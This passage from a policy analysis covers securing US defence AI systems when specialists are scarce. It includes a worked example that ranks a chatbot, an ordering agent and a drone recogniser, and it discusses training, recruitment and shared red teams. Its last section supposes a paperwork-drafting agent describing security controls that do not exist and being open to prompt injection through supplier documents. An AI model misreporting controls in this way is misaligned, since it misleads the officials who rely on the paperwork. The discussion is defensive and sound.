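The fairest general rule is that whoever can prevent a problem most cheaply should pay to prevent it. A developer can repair a model once for every customer, so it should pay to secure the model. Only the operator can decide that an agent doesn't need access to maintenance records, so it should pay to manage privileges and connections and to run local tests. Taxpayers may end up paying for both, because suppliers will include their costs in the price, but the rule still gives each side a reason to prevent the problems it controls. The rule needs some exceptions for small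 suppliers, which may be unable to afford the same security as a large AI company. DOD could pay directly for a small firm's security if it needs that firm's product.

### Ranking systems when defenders are scarce

Even with a good contract, an agency may have more work than people. It could give every system an equal share of the available hours, but that would protect a travel chatbot as carefully as a weapon. Ranking the systems first makes better use of the hours:

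1. Rate the harm that a successful attack could do.
2. Rate how easily an outsider can influence the system.
3. Estimate how long it would take to replace the system with another tool or with people.
4. Defend components that several important systems share.
5. Remove connections and tools that nobody uses.
6. Delay or withdraw whatever the agency still can't defend.

A system that takes a long time to replace needs more protection, because the force can't simply switch it off during an attack. Withdrawing a system is cheaper when it can be replaced quickly, even if the system is dangerous. CISA already uses risk to set priorities for the narrower task of patching. In June 2026 it ordered civilian agencies to patch vulnerabilities in order of risk, ExecutiveGov reported, because AI has shortened the time attackers need to exploit a flaw after a patch comes out.

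Suppose the base around the depot has one security specialist, who can work 1,800 hours a year. The base runs three AI systems: a chatbot that answers questions about leave, the depot agent that orders parts, and a recogniser that warns of approaching drones. The ratings run from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

| | Leave chatbot | Ordering agent | Drone-warning recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible harm | 1 | 4 | 5 |
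| Outside exposure | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Time to replace | Minutes, with the leave handbook | One day, with clerks | Six months |
| Hours needed if defended separately | 300 | 900 | 1,200 |
| Hours needed after the changes below | 100 | 350 | 1,200 |

Defending all three systems separately would take 2,400 hours, 600 more than the specialist has. Cutting each system's hours by a quarter would leave 300 hours of work undone on the recogniser, the system that could cause the most deaths.

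The specialist starts with shared components. The chatbot and the agent use the same model and login service, and each estimate includes 200 hours for testing these two components. Testing them only once reduces the total to 2,200 hours.

According to the logs, nobody has asked the agent to change a maintenance record in six months. Removing the tool that makes those changes saves 250 hours of testing and access reviews, and also removes the agent's most dangerous privilege. The total is now 1,950 hours, which is still too high.

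Clerks can replace the agent in a day, so the depot withdraws the agent's power to place orders. The agent still finds parts and drafts the orders, but a clerk checks each draft and places the order in a separate system. This saves another 300 hours of security work. Checking and placing 20 orders a day, at three minutes each, takes an hour of clerks' time, or about 250 hours a year. The overall saving in labour is small, but clerks are much easier to find than security specialists.

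The three systems now need 1,650 hours, which leaves 150 for incidents. If a commander proposes a fourth system that needs 400 hours, the base should delay it until the commander finds another 250 hours or withdraws something else. An extra 250 hours would still leave no time for incidents, so a cautious base would ask for more.

The recogniser keeps its full 1,200 hours, but time alone may not make it defensible. If trials show that a cheap disguise hides most drones from it and the manufacturer has no remedy, the base should stop treating a lack of warnings as evidence that no drones are present. It could put human lookouts back on duty and keep the recogniser as an extra source of warnings. This would cost more than leaving the system as it was, but less than an attack that revealed the weakness.

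The ratings are judgements, so two people should make them separately and discuss any large differences. A system with a low rating can also give an attacker access to a more important one. For example, if the chatbot's login gives access to the ordering agent, an attacker can reach the agent through the chatbot. The specialist should therefore check what each low-rated system connects to before reducing its protection.

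The method works only if the agency switches systems off, because that removes their risk. The test office's shorter oversight list reduced the workload, but a weapon that leaves the list may still go into service. Its risk then remains and is harder to see because the office no longer oversees it.

### Training, recruitment and automation

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (AGORA, 2025) requires DOD to add the security problems of AI to its mandatory cyber training by 18 December 2026. The training could teach staff to question an agent's odd request, keep sensitive files out of unapproved tools and report strange answers. Broad training makes sense because any new user can fail to do these things.

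The required training won't produce people who can test a model for backdoors. An extra 20 minutes for 3 million people also takes a million hours, or about 556 person-years. DOD should therefore measure whether the training changes what people do, for instance by giving clerks harmless false orders before and after the course. If the share they catch rises from 80% to 90%, half as many will get through. The requirement covers troops and civilian employees but doesn't mention contractors, who can also use GenAI.mil. DOD could use its contracts to require the same training for them.

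The BRIDGE AI Act, which Representative Vince Fong introduced in November 2026, would address the lack of specialists more directly. According to ExecutiveGov, CISA would run a pilot programme to bring in AI experts from national laboratories, federally funded research centres, universities and companies. Borrowing people is faster than training them, and a specialist who has spent years attacking models could be worth several general recruits. The programme would need rules to stop experts from judging their own employers' products. Permanent staff would also need to learn from the experts so that CISA keeps the knowledge after they leave. Because the pilot would serve CISA, DOD would need its own similar scheme. Like the AI INSIGHT Act, the bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it.

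Sharing red teams would get more testing from the staff that agencies already have. Suppose ten agencies each need a team of four for eight weeks a year. If each hires its own team, they need 40 people, who spend most of the year on other work. Together the agencies need 80 weeks of team time, and two shared teams working 46 weeks each can provide 92 with only eight people.

Two teams would be busy 87% of the time, so an agency with an urgent update might have to wait. A third team would lower that to 58% and still require only 12 people. Shared testers would also need clearances for many systems and time to learn each one. DOD's test office has complained about problems that arise when assessors have to cover unfamiliar weapons. It would be sensible to have separate shared teams for language models and for sensors, with someone from the agency working alongside the testers.

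AI agents could also prepare the paperwork for an authorisation to operate by collecting scan results, matching them to the required controls and drafting the list of remaining weaknesses. If this cut the work from 40 hours per system to 15, including checking, DOD would save about 9,450 hours across 378 systems, or roughly five person-years. Specialists could spend that time on tests that software can't do.

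An agent that drafts security paperwork could convincingly describe a control that doesn't exist. Each claim should therefore link to a scan, setting or test result that a person can open, and the authorising official should check a random sample of these links. The agent would also be open to prompt injection through suppliers' documents, and its files would describe the weaknesses of every system it works on. For these reasons, it should be able to read only one system's evidence at a time, and should not be able to change that evidence or submit the finished file. With those limits, drafting paperwork is a good early use of agents, because a person can correct a bad draft before anyone relies on it.
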